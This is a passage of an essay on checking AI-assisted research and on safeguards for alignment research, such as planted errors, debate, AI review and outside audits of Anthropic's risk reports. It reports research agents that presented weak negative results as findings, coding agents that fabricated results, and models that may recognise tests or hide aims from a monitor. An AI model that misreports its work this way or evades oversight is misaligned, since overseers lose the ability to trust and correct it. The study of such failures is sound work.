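A working scientist is less likely than Brooks to believe she has overturned mathematics, but she can influence a model's answer just as easily. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 physicians diagnosing written cases. Some saw the answer from a customised GPT-4 first, while others gave it their own diagnoses before seeing its answer. The model's instructions were to analyse each case independently.

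In a sample of 58 cases, the model included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in its answer 48 percent of the time if it had already seen them, and 3 percent of the time if it had not. A physician could easily have mistaken the model's agreement for a second opinion. The researchers made this comparison after the trial and on a small sample, but the difference is very large. The safest approach for a researcher is to give a fresh model the evidence without her conclusion or her name.

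She can still write down her own answer before she looks at the model's, which lets her compare the two and guards against hindsight bias. The evidence that answering first improves results is mixed. In the same trial, physicians who answered first scored 82 percent and those who saw the model's answer first scored 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75 percent. The model was good at these cases, though, so physicians had few chances to benefit from disagreeing with it.

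A test's time limit can also change its result. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision. People who began without a language model wrote better essays than people who had one from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse essays when they had only 10. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so a researcher could not have relied on them to tell which way of working was better.

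### Explaining, predicting and asking "what if"

A researcher can also test herself by closing the conversation and writing a step-by-step explanation from memory. This tends to lower confidence, for reasons that are still disputed, but the explanation is more useful than the feeling of insight because she can check it for missing steps. Zhi and colleagues found that among people given 30 minutes, those who used a model from the start remembered less of the documents, which is another reason to do this test without one. Even a good explanation shows only that she understands the account, which may still be false.

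"What if" questions go further, because answering them requires something the account didn't already contain. Ylikoski proposed them as the measure of understanding, but they are less reliable as prompts in software. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts by GPT-4o, some with deliberate errors. One group had to say what would happen if a step in the plan changed, another had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

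People found the "what if" questions more helpful, but the group that got them accepted flawed work most often. The group that looked for assumptions accepted it least often, though neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks gave the opposite ranking for accuracy. It also reversed which tasks were hardest, so a coding mistake is one possible explanation. The experiment is weak evidence for either kind of question, but it does show that a prompt can feel useful without helping people find errors.

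Unlike these participants, a researcher can often check what would have happened if a step had changed. She can choose a "what if" question that a small experiment will answer, write down her prediction, and then run the experiment. The best experiment is one where her explanation predicts a different result from rival explanations. If the full experiment would take too many resources, eggsyntax suggests shrinking the hypothesis until a smaller experiment can test it.

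### Tools that make people think first

Designers have tried to build similar safeguards into software. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt users before they can simply accept an answer. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with reasons, and identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the pictures. The forcing designs made participants either answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

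| How people saw the suggestion | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediately, with reasons | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| With a forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people much better at catching the AI's mistakes, though still far worse than people who never saw its suggestions. Overall performance didn't change, so people apparently did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so we can't conclude from this experiment that answering first is the best of them. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust a design less the better it protected them from mistakes.

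Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A useful test for any explanation a researcher asks a model to give is therefore whether it makes the answer easier to check than to work out.

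*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o. All 400 participants answered each question themselves, then saw the advice and could change their answers. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice, another saw highlights on the words the model had been less certain of, and a third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers law-school reasoning questions where the participant's answer differed from the model's.

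| Kind of advice | Switched when the advice was right | Kept their answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers helped people resist bad advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more good advice. The net effect depends on how accurate the model is. If it is right in half the disagreements, roughly as it was here, highlighting raises the share of correct decisions from 55 to 57 percent. If it is right in 90 percent of them and people behave the same way, highlighting lowers that share from 64 to 53 percent.

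The reminder was the only design that significantly improved the balance, and only on the reasoning questions. No design improved it when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day. People took considerably longer to use the implied answers, and highlighting made them rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the reasoning questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to take the advice than after a right one.

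Expressing uncertainty in words, as Steyvers and colleagues did, may work better than highlighting. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites another experiment in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person. It also reports that questions designed to make people reason about an answer can help them recognise flawed claims. Most questions a chatbot asks, such as which format the user would like, aren't designed to do this.

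Asking for shorter answers probably won't help people find mistakes. Long explanations make people more confident, but *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that length alone did not reliably affect how well they detected errors. People's accuracy depended mainly on whether the explanation was correct.

### Which of this has been tested on researchers?

Very little of this advice has been tested on researchers. Most of these experiments used members of the public, and none asked scientists to judge a result of their own. Carrying out a small test has the best support, because Si and colleagues had researchers do it and found that it exposed weaknesses experts had missed when judging the ideas on paper. The trial with physicians is the closest evidence on answering first and on hiding one's opinion from the model. Asking a fresh model whether a breakthrough is real rests on Brooks's case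 and sensible reasoning. Explaining from memory and answering "what if" questions are also reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help researchers catch a model's mistakes.

### Three tests on one failed run

The researcher whose training run failed could do three of these tests in an afternoon and the following night. According to the model's page, the run failed because corrupted data arrived while the learning rate was near its peak.

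First she puts the page away and explains the failure from memory. She can say why bad data would cause large corrections and why these would damage the network, but not why the loss stayed high after the bad data had passed. This shows that she had taken the page to explain more than it did, though what it says may still be correct.

Next she writes down what should happen if she restarts the run from a copy of the network saved a few hours before the jump. She includes two rival explanations: that the learning rate was too high for any data, and that the data would have caused the jump at any learning rate.

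| Restarted run | If it took both | If the learning rate was enough | If the data was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same learning rate | Jump | Jump | Jump |
| Clean data, same learning rate | No jump | Jump | No jump |
| Same data, lower learning rate | No jump | No jump | Jump |

When she fills in the table, she sees that she can't use the original logs to choose between the three explanations, because all three predict the jump she saw. The first restart won't help her choose either, but she needs it to check that the failure happens again. If it doesn't, the cause may have been something else, such as a faulty machine.

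Then she runs all three overnight. Suppose the loss jumps in the first two but not in the third. The learning rate was enough to cause the failure, and cleaning the data would not have prevented it. She should repeat the runs in case the result was a fluke, and she still doesn't know why the loss failed to recover. But she can now warn a colleague who is about to start a run with clean data and the same learning rate. Based on the model's page, she would have thought that run was safe.

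## What would make alignment research reward actual progress?

The researcher with the failed training run could restart it to see which explanation was right, but she can't run a similar experiment to find out whether her company's new model would stay honest if it had real power. When a research programme consists largely of such questions, researchers need other ways to check whether their work is sound, or the programme will reward work that only looks sound. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, which all leave some judgements to people but differ in which ones.

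### Questions that someone has already answered

A convincing but wrong answer is less likely to fool a grader who knows the right one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ends. An agent could receive a project's notes, meeting records and code up to a certain point and continue from there. Graders could then compare its work with what the human team did next.

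Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

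The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed ideas much like the authors' own, dismissed them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. A second system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

People who have spent months on a question are well placed to distinguish real progress from work that only looks like progress. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

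But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The sample was also only two papers, and stronger models have come out since. Grading more papers this way would be hard because each one takes an expert days.

Tests like this also require that somebody has already done the research, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out about benchmarks for research agents. Agents could do well on all of them and still fail on questions nobody has answered. Graders also have to check the work behind the written paper. *Into the Unknown* cites a study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80 percent of tasks.

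### Planting errors

Researchers can test the reviewers too, by planting errors for them to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence in one paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

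The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. A careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements, but none of the systems did. This weakness would matter in alignment research, where the worst flaw might be an experiment that nobody thought to run.

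Planted errors can also help reviewers estimate how many real errors remain:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 10 percent of the planted errors of some type and find 20 real errors of that type, there are probably about 200 real ones in total. Litvak suggests a version of this method but doubts that it would work yet. The method can't produce an estimate for a type of error that reviewers never catch, and it assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

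False alarms would inflate the estimate, and Litvak did not measure them. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a design that can measure false alarms. AI systems review a clean copy of each paper and three copies with a few planted errors, which range from subtle to blatant.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving AI safety researchers faulty AI work without warning them, to see whether they noticed the flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they would probably miss subtle ones too. Its writer now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. In the closest experiments, auditors searched for objectives that researchers had hidden in a model, but those auditors knew they were looking for something.

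### Review by other AIs

A programme could have a separate copy of a model review each piece of research. This is cheap, since the best system in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents a paper. A fresh copy isn't influenced by earlier conversation, but it has the same training as the copy that did the work. When Litvak ran the same model several times, the extra runs found no new errors, whereas general-purpose models from three companies together caught 91 of the 100 errors.

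This is some evidence that AI reviewers don't all share the same blind spots, and a good reason to use models from different developers. But combining reviewers also combines their false alarms. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, but someone would still have to decide which were correct.

A correct review also has to change what happens next. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get AI reviews of their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human graders later found. The agents added caveats but continued with the same unpromising ideas. A programme would therefore need a person, or at least a firm rule, to stop a project whose reviews stay bad.

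AI reviewers are not always this strict. Greenblatt's often overstated what a project had achieved. Companies have also begun to use AI to review safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. That assessment covers other Claude models, which may share the reviewer's blind spots, so a favourable review from another developer's model would be stronger evidence.

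### Fewer papers to check

AI agents could write far more papers than people can read. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent regularly condense a research programme's papers into a few new ones, a process they call compactification. A second agent reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. The better its predictions, the higher the new papers score, and developers could train the first agent to raise this score.

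People would then have a manageable amount to check, and fewer hidden connections to consider when they combined the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this for future research, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The score would measure whether the new papers are faithful to the old ones, not whether either set is true. If 500 papers share a false assumption, a perfect condensation into five will preserve their mistaken conclusions, although people are more likely to notice the assumption when they have only five papers to read.

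The second agent might also guess many conclusions without help. Suppose it can predict 70 percent of them before reading the new papers and 90 percent afterwards. Only the 20-point gain comes from the papers, and the first agent has no incentive to explain the 70 percent that the second could already predict, even if human readers need the explanation.

### Debate

Debate is one of the main methods of scalable oversight. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in a clever argument, but training can reward the opposing model for pointing it out.

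Someone who asks a single chatbot hears only one side, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with this adviser than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

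*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but they were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The paper reports this as a benefit that carried over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise provides no real evidence of one.

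When weaker AI models judged the debates, results ranged from significant improvements in accuracy to losses. This is a problem because a large research programme would have far too many debates for people to judge them all.

In early experiments where judges answered questions about a text, debate was often no better than simpler methods. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. This raised accuracy by 12.9 percent on average, and by up to 27.5 percent.

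Judges may not keep up as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw. All four succeeded less often as that system became stronger. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could judge new string theory research, even after listening to AIs debate it. Judging work at the level of the best human experts should still be easier than judging superhuman work.

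### Splitting a judgement into parts

People can also split a hard judgement into easier ones, check those and combine the results. This has worked best in mathematics and programming, where each step may have an answer that people can check. Open-ended work often lacks such answers, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate and methods like this one for that kind of work.

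Bowkis and colleagues raise objections to relying on debate or task-splitting for safety assessments. One of the four, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate. They point out that some parts of a split task will still be hard to judge. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a small model with a planted fault reveals about a much larger one. Splitting the task helps only if questions like this are easier than the original.

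They also argue that current methods have no good way to combine the parts. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so if every step is right, the conclusion is too. In a safety assessment, however, the answer to each part is a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another.

Suppose a model can do serious harm only if a test fails to reveal its hidden aim and a monitor then fails to flag what it does. Two judges correctly estimate that each failure has a 5 percent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.25 percent, or 1 in 400. If any model that gets past the test will also get past the monitor, the chance of both is 5 percent, or 1 in 20. The overall risk estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 even if the judges are right about each failure.

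### Training on work that people can check

Developers could instead train agents on tasks people can check, and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score. An agent that predicts well may have learned what makes models behave as they do, and could use this knowledge to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only have learned to predict misleading results.

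Some people expect that training AI on more kinds of checkable tasks will improve its judgement in general. Language models already write well, for instance, although no program can fully check good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on their feedback. This success is therefore little evidence of how models will do on tasks that people systematically misjudge.

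The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied are also a reason for caution, because they were good at engineering, much of which a computer can check, but poor at judging when they had answered a research question. Carlsmith considers another route, training a model to imitate a leading researcher until people can trust it on questions they can't check. Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether this would work, partly because any one person has produced a limited amount of work for a model to learn from.

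Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to test which skills carry over. Researchers would train each of several older models on a different checkable task, then see which does best on research that people have completed since the models were trained. Older models suit this test because more finished research is new to them. The results might not apply to more capable models, or to questions less like those people have already answered.

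### Mapping shared assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. In its August report, Anthropic argued in roughly this form. It used four narrower claims to support one of its main claims, that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. One of the four drew on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones. Anthropic acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. If they do, both of these claims could be weaker than they look.

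A Bayesian belief network is a diagram that makes such connections explicit. Each point represents something uncertain, such as whether models recognise tests, and arrows lead from it to whatever depends on it. Analysts estimate how likely each thing is, given the things that point to it. A computer can then work out how a change in one estimate affects the others. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020 that safety cases use these networks.

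In the earlier illustration, a system passed ten studies that all assumed it couldn't tell when someone was testing it. In a network, that assumption would point to all ten results, and the analyst would have to estimate the chance that it was false.

| Chance that the assumption is false | Chance that the system is unsafe after passing all ten studies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
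| 30% | 23% |

The network can't supply this estimate, but it shows the analyst how much depends on it. If a new model turned out to recognise tests, she could change that one figure and see every conclusion it affected.

She still has to think of the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a group of papers can be connected in a way that doesn't show up between any two of them. Even a complete diagram would contain many estimates that are hard to check. The researchers suggest testing how well agents predict sets of related events, such as whether several banks will fail in the same year. These questions will have definite answers, and they would show whether agents can combine connected probabilities.

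### Outside review

A company that assesses its own model may read ambiguous evidence too favourably, and an outside reviewer can catch this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, objected that the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

The public version of Anthropic's August report described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it said the company might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

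The two wordings differ little numerically, but the choice between them affected how close Anthropic seemed to its own early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

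METR could make this criticism because it had seen the private figures, though it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions meant readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR had less access when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, which is closer to the assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument but can do little to check the experiments behind it.

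Access has since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

The company linked the change to an accord that it and five others signed with President Trump in September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. All six companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

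Outside review should become more common, but AI companies may have to choose their auditors before standards for it exist. An auditor of internal controls can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and showed its board the results. It is harder to judge whether those results show that a model is safe. An auditor who tries will need experts, access to unpublished evidence and the freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

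### Making models less prone to plausible errors

The other safeguards mostly try to catch convincing mistakes after models make them. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Demski proposed that safety researchers help to build models that make fewer mistakes of this kind. Such a model would apply what it knows wherever it is relevant and recognise the limits of its knowledge. If a valid argument didn't lead to the answer the user wanted, the model would say so instead of inventing a step. Demski hoped to build such models using ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of reasoning with uncertainty about unproved statements.

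Critics objected that Demski's proposal would also speed up dangerous AI. One argued that the main thing AI still lacks before it becomes dangerous is the ability to form a correct understanding of any complex subject, which is the same ability Demski was proposing to improve. If useful help and serious danger both arrive a day sooner, alignment researchers gain no extra time to use the help before the danger arrives. The critic wrote that they might as well wait six months for better models.

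Demski agreed that the work would probably speed up AI, but thought that abrupt failures were themselves dangerous. People are apt to trust a model too much if it does very well on everything they can easily test and then fails suddenly on harder work. Demski compared the choice to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who lives near cliffs. The shoes make the teenager faster, but also improve their reactions and judgement.

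The reply is persuasive only if companies will race ahead anyway and would slow down if their own models produced warnings. The critic's point about timing is strong because companies already have commercial reasons to reduce errors and will probably make much of this progress without safety researchers. Demski called the proposal conjectural, and no experiment has measured whether such work would help alignment research more than it increased the danger.

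### What each safeguard leaves to people

| Safeguard | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|
| Research that people have finished | Whether success on it predicts success on unanswered questions |
| Planted errors | Whether real errors are similar |
| Review by other AIs | Which criticisms are right, and when to stop a project |
| Condensing many papers into a few | Whether the conclusions are true |
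| Debate | Which side is right |
| Splitting a task into parts | The hardest parts, and how all of them fit together |
| Training on checkable tasks | Whether the skill carries over |
| Belief networks | Which assumptions to include, and how likely each is to be false |
| Outside review | Whether to trust the reviewer about evidence that stays private |
| Less error-prone models | Whether a model has become more truthful or only more convincing |

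Researchers can use finished research and planted errors to measure how well the other safeguards work. For instance, they could plant the same false assumption in 50 papers and give them to several groups of reviewers. One group would hear a debate, another would read a condensed version, and a third would draw a belief network. If none of the groups noticed the assumption, a company would have little reason to expect these methods to reveal a false assumption that nobody had planted.
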